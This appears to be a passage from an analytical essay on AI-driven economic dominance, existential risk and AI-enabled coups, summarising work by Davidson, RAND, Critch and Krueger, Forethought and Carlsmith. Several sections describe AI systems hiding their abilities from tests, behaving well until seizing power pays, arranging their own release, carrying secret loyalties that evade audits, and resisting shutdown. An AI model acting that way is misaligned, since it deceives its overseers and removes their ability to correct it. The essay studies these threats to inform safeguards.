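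But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. Each country's share would stay the same, so a leader with more than half could still outgrow the rest, or use that prospect to negotiate a favourable trade deal. But the losses might not be equal. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost one-third of theirs, its share would fall to 43%. Davidson thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is especially plausible, and this would give the leader time to replace its foreign suppliers.

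Davidson finds diffusion a much stronger objection, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Such copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States when they were catching up. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also train a model on the outputs of one they pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

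Diffusion would be even harder to prevent because American AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. The American government could ban companies from selling this help, but they would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks that only a tightly coordinated leader would accept these losses, such as a small group that had seized power or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

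Members of an alliance might also worry that they would be excluded next. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the world's output, 51 of them could leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and after seven such rounds only two people would remain. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first alliance. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

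He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He does not know whether any country would do so. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead.

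A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody yet owns. One such resource is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy available in the solar system, and its rivals could not undo that by copying its technology later.

Davidson thinks that a single company could conceivably outgrow the world, but probably would not. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need more machines and buildings than everyone else, who together own about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled its capital once a year instead, it would have about $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally expected yearly doubling soon after AI matched human abilities, but he later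 came to think faster doubling more plausible, because software might improve enormously before the company began to build.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Davidson does not calculate how much diffusion would cancel out self-reinforcing growth, but Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND that compares the two. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that reinforces itself until a follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma leaves open whether such a lead would also bring military or political domination.

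The model has a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them:

- Technology (*x*): how capable each side's AI is.
- Deployment (*z*): how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware (*h*): how much physical capacity, such as chips, data centres and energy, each side has for running AI.

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The income gap (*y*) depends on technology, deployment and a further gap in ordinary capital. The three main gaps change at these rates:

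- Technology: *φ* + *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *βz*
- Deployment: *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z* − *τ* × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if any)
- Hardware: *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*<sub>h</sub>*h*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are head starts, which last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. Each *λ* measures the effect of a gap on its own growth. It is negative if followers catch up by copying, and a value of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years. The remaining terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it widely (*β*), better AI encourages wider use (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). If deployment outgrows hardware, the shortage slows deployment (*τ*), and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

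After the head starts fade, a lead can keep growing through any of three feedback loops:

- Intelligence explosion: *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive, so a lead in technology increases itself faster than rivals can copy it. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is 0.5 and nothing else matters, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after 17 months and sixteenfold after 33.
- Development flywheel: wider use improves AI, and better AI encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if *βρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>, even if both *λ*s are negative.
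- Hardware reinvestment: hardware limits deployment, but the leader's extra income buys more of it. The lead grows if *βμ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>(*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*).

In Sytsma's example of a flywheel, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and *λ*<sub>x</sub> and *λ*<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2. The feedback (*βρ* = 0.81) exceeds the decay (*λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub> = 0.04), so the lead grows. In an example where AI progress stalls, the feedback is 0.005 and the decay is 0.0625, so the lead disappears. In a third example, the feedback is 0.08 and the decay is 0.0225, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, but a shortage limits the gap.

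Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges, and recorded the outcomes after 20 years. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Investment | Lead closes | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
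| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

To become 100 times as rich as an equal rival in 20 years, a leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. A 100-fold gap opened in about half of all runs. A longer head start made this more common but hardly changed how often the lead closed. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the others. The flywheel alone drove only two, partly because hardware tends to run short as deployment grows.

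These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *λ*<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which makes it positive in 62.5% of draws. The ranges for *β* and *ρ* run from 0 to 1 because nobody has data on them. If both are 0.5, the middle value, the feedback is 0.25. That exceeds the strongest decay the ranges allow, 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, so a lead would grow whenever hardware was plentiful. Many of the growing leads were also small. In the runs where the lead stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

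Sytsma then tested policies that a follower could adopt when the leader became five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, and slows its technical progress. *Ecosystem containment* limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

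| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Strong denial was more effective when the follower began earlier. If the follower began while the gap was still small, it prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of the cases with an intelligence explosion.

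Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action, but the results only partly support this. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points and was three times as successful as weak denial. These figures also come from only about 80 runs. In the explosion cases, strong denial lowers *λ*<sub>x</sub> by 0.06, which makes it negative only if it started below 0.06. Denial therefore fails against most intelligence explosions partly because Sytsma assumes that it has so little effect. A real follower might be unable to attempt denial unless it or its allies made something that the leader could not replace.

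Sytsma makes two especially strong assumptions, that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. Without the assumption about labour, a decisive advantage is still possible, but wider deployment adds less to income while people still do much of the work. The model also leaves out new alliances and keeps the rate of catching up constant, however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if large gaps were easier to close, leads that grow without limit in the model might level off at a very large size.

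### Past races and present rivals

Both Davidson and Sytsma have to guess how quickly rivals would catch up. A table of past technology races in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* provides some evidence. In four of the races between the United States and the Soviet Union, the second country followed within about four years.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
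| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (a less powerful design) | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 (without reaching orbit) | Under 1 month |

A lead in one technology did not guarantee a lead in the next, since the Americans were first with both bombs but the Soviets were first in space. But none of these technologies could help improve itself. If AI capability doubled every four months, a 49-month lead would make the leader nearly 5,000 times as capable as its rival, and a four-month lead only twice as capable. The historical gaps suggest that a determined rival usually catches up within a few years, but in AI that might be too late.

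Tests of current models suggest much shorter gaps. In Air and colleagues' replication experiments, GPT-5.4 did better than a Claude model released four months earlier but worse than one released a month earlier, so OpenAI was roughly one to four months behind Anthropic on this task.

Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, matched GPT-5.4 at replication when refused attempts were excluded, although it had a smaller model to copy. Even so, the result suggests that a skill can become freely available soon after the leading companies' models acquire it. But a downloadable model could match the leading models at replication and still be far behind them at research.

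Outsiders can test only the models that companies release or share. A company that kept its best system for its own research, as Kokotajlo imagined, could pull ahead while the released models still seemed close in ability.

Theft would close a gap in software much faster than a gap in hardware. If a rival stole the leader's best model, *x* in Sytsma's equations would fall to about zero, but *h* would stay the same. The original leader could still run more copies of the model than the rival and use them to pull ahead again. Export controls on chips could preserve this advantage even if the leader failed to protect its models. The controls would matter less if developers learned to get the same results from fewer chips.

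### How much AI could speed up AI research

Sytsma's upper limit for *λ*<sub>x</sub>, which allows the most extreme intelligence explosions in the model, comes from a forecast by Eth and Davidson (2025). They estimate that software improvements have recently had the same effect as doubling the computing power available for AI about every six months. They think this progress might become three to six times as fast if AI took over AI research.

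Sytsma converts the forecast into a value for *λ*<sub>x</sub>. Doubling every six months is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year, so a leader that progressed four times as fast as its rival would gain an extra 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying, so *λ*<sub>x</sub> is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. Studies of past progress offer some support for the one-half figure, but the one-quarter figure is only an assumption.

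The conversion also makes the explosion stronger than the forecast implies once the lead is large. A leader that always progressed four times as fast would add the same amount to the logarithmic gap each year. But in Sytsma's equation, *λ*<sub>x</sub> multiplies the gap, so the leader adds more each year as it pulls ahead. The two yearly additions are equal only when the gap is 1, when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good.

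Whether research could become four times as fast depends mainly on the work AI cannot speed up. If AI did 75% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go four times as fast. If AI did only half the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. Experiments could be the main delay, since a training run takes just as long when AI has written the code. When Wang predicted that self-improving AI was close, he listed experimentation among the things models still lacked.

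UK AISI found rapid improvement on hour-long software tasks, which shows that AI can do more of the work but doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Faster progress in capabilities would be more direct evidence that AI is speeding up research, and UK AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber tasks did fall. But companies could have achieved that by spending more on chips and researchers, with little help from AI. Isolating AI's contribution would require comparing research teams that had the same people and chips but different AI tools.

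Even a large speed-up might not widen the leader's advantage. If rivals could quickly copy the leader's research systems and had enough chips to run them, the leader would keep almost none of its advantage instead of a quarter. AI would then progress much faster everywhere, without putting any one developer far ahead.

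## How a prepotent system could end in catastrophe

A prepotent system could be dangerous even if no developer were ahead of the others and nobody meant any harm. Critch and Krueger explain why in what they call the *human fragility argument*:

1. People need a narrow range of physical conditions to survive.
2. A prepotent system changes the whole Earth, and people cannot stop or reverse the change.
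3. Most possible changes on that scale would, if they continued, violate at least one of the conditions people need.
4. A prepotent system is therefore likely to be unsurvivable unless people work deliberately to make it safe.

Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and tolerable levels of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines can do without most of these, and already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system could therefore make the Earth uninhabitable for people and keep running.

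The third step is the hardest to establish. Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but think there are so many that one might well occur. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 routes, each with an independent 2% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. But this depends heavily on the routes' independence. If all 50 could only occur together, the chance would be 2%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 100%.

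A single safety property might also block every route. If the system had a 95% chance of always keeping the Earth within the limits of human survival, the 64% would fall to about 3%. Critch and Krueger give no figure of their own. They write that it is difficult to tell how dangerous a particular system is, or how much of the danger further safety work would remove, without a rigorous theory of global human safety.

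Humanity itself does not fit the third step easily. It has, by definition, changed the Earth as much as the impact condition requires, yet its population has grown to more than eight billion. This is partly because people made most of these changes for their own benefit and could stop some of the harmful ones. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Under a prepotent system, people would lose this ability to stop harmful changes. The argument is therefore much stronger for a change that continues than for a single large change that ends.

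Critch and Krueger also ask whether anyone could run a prepotent technology as safely as the best-run hazardous organisations operate, and do so indefinitely. Some of those organisations have operated for decades without an accident, but the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents* holds that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Even a very good record over a few decades would not show that a system could run safely indefinitely. A system with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year would have a 3% chance of failing within 30 years, but 63% within 1,000. The operators of a nuclear plant can shut it down for repairs, which nobody could do with a prepotent system.

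### Systems that people train and select

Critch and Krueger expect an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system to kill everyone, just as people would die on an arbitrarily generated planet. But AI systems aren't generated arbitrarily, because developers train them, test them and discard the ones that behave badly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith makes a similar point about the popular comparison of humans under AI to chimpanzees under humans. People control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He finds it plausible that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking during training would help a lot.

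Critch and Krueger largely accept this. They say the danger depends on which systems people are likely to build, which depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. The comparison with a random planet therefore describes a world where nobody makes that effort.

But developers can select against only the faults they notice. Carlsmith points out that with methods like today's, developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. Some harms also appear only at a scale that nobody can test in advance.

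Heat is a simple example, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or about 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which hardly warms the planet. If an automated industry started at this level, ran on nuclear power and grew by 10% a year, after 48 years it would give off 100 times as much heat, enough to warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After 97 years it would give off 10,000 times as much, which is more than the Earth absorbs from the sun, and everybody would have died well before then.

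A developer who tested one of these factories would find nothing wrong with it. Heat might stop the industry's growth, since electronics also fail when they overheat, but many chips tolerate temperatures that would kill a person. Developers could prevent this particular disaster by limiting growth, but only if they foresaw it. Training and selection therefore protect best against harms that somebody has foreseen.

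### How hard is extinction to cause?

Vermeer, who wrote RAND's study of ways to counter a rogue AI, also led a RAND project on whether AI could kill every human being. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. The team did not ask whether AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They examined three methods:

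- Nuclear war: even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- Disease: a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
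- Climate change: carbon dioxide would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would, and people produce a greater mass of plastic every year.

Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard but possible. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. He writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

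This is good evidence that a hostile AI could not easily kill everyone with existing weapons, but it is weaker evidence about prepotent AI, because some of the obstacles would already be gone. An AI that had become prepotent by running its own mines, power stations and factories would control key physical systems and could operate without people. It would not have to hide, since nobody could stop it. It might also cause extinction without having that as an objective, as the example of heat suggests. The greenhouse gases in Vermeer's third scenario could likewise be a by-product. Chip factories already use some very powerful greenhouse gases, although they release far less than the scenario requires.

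The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, made a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, or about 0.01%, and the country then surrendered.

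The figure leaves out everyone else who died in the invasion. The Dutch also surrendered partly because they could hope to survive an occupation and see their allies win the war. People who expected extinction would have much less reason to give up. Still, the Observatory is right that it takes far less violence to make people lose control than to make them extinct. RAND's calculations of how many people each weapon could kill do not measure how easily an AI could gain control.

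A reader of the Observatory's article asked for a concrete method of extinction that RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that a ruler could order part of the population to kill the rest, or to build weapons under a false pretext. An AI would have to gain a ruler's control over people before it could use either method.

RAND's confidence in human adaptability also has limits. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, points out that some cataclysms in the Earth's past might wipe out humanity if they happened today. It says that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people highly value its benefits. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would also protect people from one another,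 but people could not enforce greenhouse gas limits on an industry they had already lost the power to stop.

### Five ways to deploy an unsurvivable system

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so Critch and Krueger ask how people could still deploy an unsurvivable system. They sort the possibilities with a series of questions about the developers, and the first "yes" determines the type.

| Question | Type of deployment | Safeguard |
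|---|---|---|
| Was no single team mainly responsible for developing the system? | Uncoordinated development | Respected assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
| Did the team fail to see that the system was, or would become, prepotent? | Unrecognised prepotence | A scientific theory for recognising prepotence |
| Did the team fail to see that the system was, or would become, misaligned? | Unrecognised misalignment | A rigorous discipline for aligning powerful systems and detecting misalignment |
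| Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? | Involuntary deployment | Ways for developers to recognise and prevent harmful uses of their inventions |
| None of the above | Voluntary deployment | Measures to stop misguided people from building or deploying such systems |

Group A's system, which became prepotent by using Group B's published algorithm, is an example of uncoordinated development. Critch and Krueger compare the problem to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interests and the danger comes from their combined emissions. They warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", a stock of public algorithms and hardware that eventually combine into something humanity could not survive. Guarding against this would be difficult, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. A thousand tools form almost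 500,000 pairs, and a dangerous combination might need three or more tools.

Developers could fail to recognise that a system is prepotent. For instance, a company might deploy a system to manage deliveries and keep checking the software without noticing how much of the economy it had come to run. Testing could make the problem worse, because if developers discard every system that shows a dangerous ability, the ones they keep will include any whose dangerous abilities the tests missed. This could happen without any system intending to deceive, but a system that can plan and reason about people might also learn to hide its abilities because doing so helps it pursue its assigned objective. Critch and Krueger expect a system with unrecognised prepotence to be misaligned as well, since its developers would have based their safety work on false assumptions about what it could do.

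A team could know its system was prepotent and still fail to recognise that it was misaligned. For example, the team might deploy the system to repair the climate permanently because it overestimated how well the system was aligned. Good behaviour after deployment would be only limited reassurance because, as Carlsmith explains, a misaligned system with long-term goals may have reason to behave well for years, until seizing power is worth the risk of discovery.

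In an involuntary deployment, the developers may know how dangerous their system is. A careful team might be studying it in isolation when hackers steal the code and run it, perhaps without realising what it can do. Staff might also release it by mistake, soldiers might take it by force, or the system might arrange its own release. The break-in at Hugging Face was a much less serious failure of this kind. Critch and Krueger also include systems that become unsurvivable after release, either because of interactions the developers failed to control or because a war has left humanity weaker.

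Someone might also deploy an unsurvivable system on purpose. Critch and Krueger give indifference, malice and confusion as possible reasons. An army might hope to control such a system and use it to threaten an enemy, or a well-meaning developer might accept a misguided moral argument for deploying it, perhaps one that an AI system had produced. This danger would remain even if alignment became easy, because a developer who does not care about human survival has no reason to use safe methods. A reliable way to align AI would therefore help most against unrecognised misalignment, and much less against theft or malice.

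### Why races make accidents more likely

Critch and Krueger describe an unsafe development race as one in which teams competing for wealth or power take risks that society would consider irresponsible. A team may know how hard alignment is and still move resources from safety to capability in order to win.

This makes all five kinds of deployment more likely. Competing teams are less likely to coordinate, and they have less time to discover what their systems can do or whether they are aligned. Good security is also hard to set up in a hurry, so accidents and thefts become more likely. An army or terrorist group that is losing the race might also deploy its system deliberately to try to overthrow its competitors.

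A team might risk its own extinction to be the first to deploy a prepotent system. Suppose a careful team's system would have a 2% chance of killing everyone, a hurried team's would have a 10% chance, and only the first deployment matters. A team that takes more care and loses to a hurried rival gives up the prize and still faces a 10% risk. Its care reduces the risk only if it can win anyway or if the rival also slows down. A team that expects neither may decide to hurry, and its rival may reason the same way.

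Carlsmith discusses the same pressure in terms of an *alignment tax*, the extra resources or loss of performance that come with using a safer method. Without strong coordination, the tax puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. It also weakens people who use safe AI to defend themselves against unsafe AI. The tax varies with the method, so a race would be less dangerous if researchers found safe methods with a low tax.

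People may also become worse at discussing the danger. Critch and Krueger fear that repeated false alarms would lead the public to ignore warnings, or that opinions about AI risk would divide along party lines, as opinions about climate change have. Researchers might also stop sharing what they know about AI risk because they think the information is too dangerous. A race would add a commercial or military reason for secrecy, making it harder for outsiders to tell whether a team was skipping precautions.

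### When the system obeys

A system that does exactly what its owners want could still be a catastrophe for everyone else. Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought thinks the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

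Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this constraint, and Forethought identifies three ways in which it could help someone seize power:

- Singular loyalty: machines that obey one leader replace soldiers and officials. Strikes and civil disobedience may then achieve little, and the leader can even replace the people who supported the coup.
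- Secret loyalty: an AI system appears to serve the public but covertly serves one person, and builds the same loyalty into the systems that it helps to design.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's machines.

Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought treats these models as evidence that secret loyalties are possible. It also notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so a plotter might need to control only part of an army's machines.

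Forethought combines the three dangers in a fictional example set in 2030. The US government puts all advanced AI development under one man, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has the systems build a secret loyalty to himself into everything they design. Security tests fail to find this loyalty, and the army deploys drones and tanks that the systems designed. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House.

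The story depends on several avoidable decisions. The government concentrates its AI development in one project, nobody outside the project can match its expertise, and the army relies on machines that human soldiers cannot override. Changing any one of these would make the coup harder. Forethought proposes safeguards that include audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of their activity and security against insiders. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these, but expects that no one person could remove some others, such as government oversight of a company. Safeguards might also discourage leaders from considering a coup.

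One reader of an online summary of the report objected that leaders who feared a coup might appoint their own allies to supervise AI companies, or speed up the race with China. Measures meant to prevent one group from taking power could then help another to do so. This is a good reason to divide oversight among institutions that do not answer to the same person.

Another objection was that a human takeover might prevent something worse. The summary had argued that so few people work on preventing coups that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader replied that, if the one-tenth figure were right, a coup might be the best thing that could happen, because it would destroy only a tenth of the future's value and might end the competition that makes an AI takeover likely. On these assumptions, a coup would be an improvement whenever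 the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

The weakness in this reasoning, as a reply pointed out, is that a successful coup would be evidence that the AI was aligned. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would have to trust the AI with power, with few people to help supervise it. If the AI then handed power to the leader, alignment would probably be working, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. Suppose the overall chance of an AI takeover is 30%, but only 5% in cases where the AI would obey a coup leader. In those cases, a coup would double the expected loss, from 5% of the future's value to 10%. In the other cases, an attempted coup might give a misaligned AI its best chance to take over.

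An AI that obeyed during a coup could still be unsafe. Another comment observed that a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place while it gathered more power, then stop obeying.

Readers also debated whether developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as they already do with building a bomb. One reader objected that an AI that acts on its own values could make those values permanent, even if they turned out to be terrible. An AI that obeys any order could serve a dictator, but training it to resist orders could also make it resist correction. A narrow refusal that blocks attempts to seize power but still lets a broad group of people correct or shut down the system might reduce both dangers, if developers could make it reliable.

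A coup might eventually affect the whole world. Forethought thinks that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first. One reader pointed out that even without a coup, people in every other country could end up living under an AI they had no say over.

The result could also outlast the ruler. Dictators die, and their successors sometimes change course, but a ruler with obedient machines could order them to enforce a set of laws forever and ignore all later orders, including his own. If their effect on the world was large enough and nobody could override them, the machines would then be prepotent. The outcome would not be unsurvivable if humanity lived on, but it could be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, because people might permanently lose the chance of a better future.

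### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith considers a different danger, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant to give them. His argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power. He estimates the probability of each of the argument's six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

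| Premise about the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, for instance more than $1 trillion of damage in total | Not separately shown here |
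| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Not separately shown here |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Not separately shown here |

The first three estimates multiply to about 21%. Since his overall estimate was about 5% before he raised it, he must have given the last three premises a combined probability of about 24%. Someone who accepted his 2021 estimates but was now certain of the first premise would get about 8% overall.

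Carlsmith warned that his estimates were unstable. People may underestimate how closely the premises are connected, and splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final number. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the risk with were already worried about it. He regarded his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. His figure does not cover the separate danger of coups by people who keep control of their AI.

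Carlsmith's argument differs from Critch and Krueger's mainly in the role it gives to planning. They avoid assuming that AI will resemble an agent with goals, whereas he thinks power-seeking is the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. If a harmful system does not try to keep its power, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

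This is a serious challenge to the idea that a system without goals could become prepotent, but it does not affect the fragility argument, which starts from a system that people already cannot stop. People might be unable to correct a system that doesn't resist them if it acted too fast, as a virus does, or if they depended on it too much to switch it off. Carlsmith's argument is therefore more specific about why people would lose control, while Critch and Krueger's covers more ways it could happen.

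The two arguments also count different outcomes as catastrophes. Carlsmith includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. He acknowledges that such a future might be less bad if the AI systems in charge had good aims, and that sharing power with AI may ultimately be right. But he thinks people should choose that path deliberately and with full understanding.

In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that Critch and Krueger cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines able to do every job would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's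 chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". These estimates are hard to compare because Amodei's outcome is much broader than extinction and Carlsmith's figure covers only the years to 2070, so they do not show that opinion has moved steadily from 5% to 25%.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

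## How the risk differs when change is gradual

If people gave an AI system control one useful task at a time, it would not need to hide its actions or resist shutdown. Writers usually call this danger gradual and contrast it with a sudden takeover, but that contrast combines three separate questions: how fast AI's capability rises, how many systems matter, and whether people can reverse the outcome.

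The speed of a change, the number of AI systems involved and whether the change can be reversed can vary independently. On 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to competing firms helped push American share prices down by about 9%, much of it within minutes. Critch and Krueger use this "flash crash" as a warning about interacting AI systems. It was fast and involved many systems, yet prices recovered most of their losses the same day. A single company's system might take 30 years to become indispensable, and by then nobody might be able to remove it.

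Slow change can become unstoppable partly because people lose the skills they would need to reverse it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this loss to begin before AI can do the work, since employers and students have little reason to invest in a skill that machines will soon replace. Suppose that 8% of the people who can run a service by hand retire each year, that nobody trains successors, and that restarting the service by hand would take a fifth of the original staff. After 19 years 20.5% remain, and after 20 years 18.9%. People lose the ability to take the service back at short notice during the twentieth year, even though nothing unusual happens that year.

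Critch and Krueger fear that this kind of human enfeeblement would also lead people to mismanage dangerous technologies from earlier generations. Such a decline would be hard to diagnose. When they wrote in 2020, most studies of how the internet and other media affect health were observational, so it was difficult to tell what the technology had caused or how governments should respond.

### Why one powerful system soon becomes many

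Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis* holds that soon after one person or institution can delegate important tasks to a single powerful AI system, other people will probably have incentives to gain a share of control, and the creators or their rivals will have incentives to produce more such systems. Outsiders will want a say because the system is so influential, and the creators may disagree over how to use it, especially if they didn't fully expect it to work. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce what they have seen.

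The thesis is about incentives, so it does not guarantee that copies will appear. A government might forbid sales, or the first system might become unstoppable before anyone could copy it. Slow progress makes both less likely to prevent copying, because rivals have longer to respond. Gradual change and multiple systems therefore tend to occur together, though neither requires the other.

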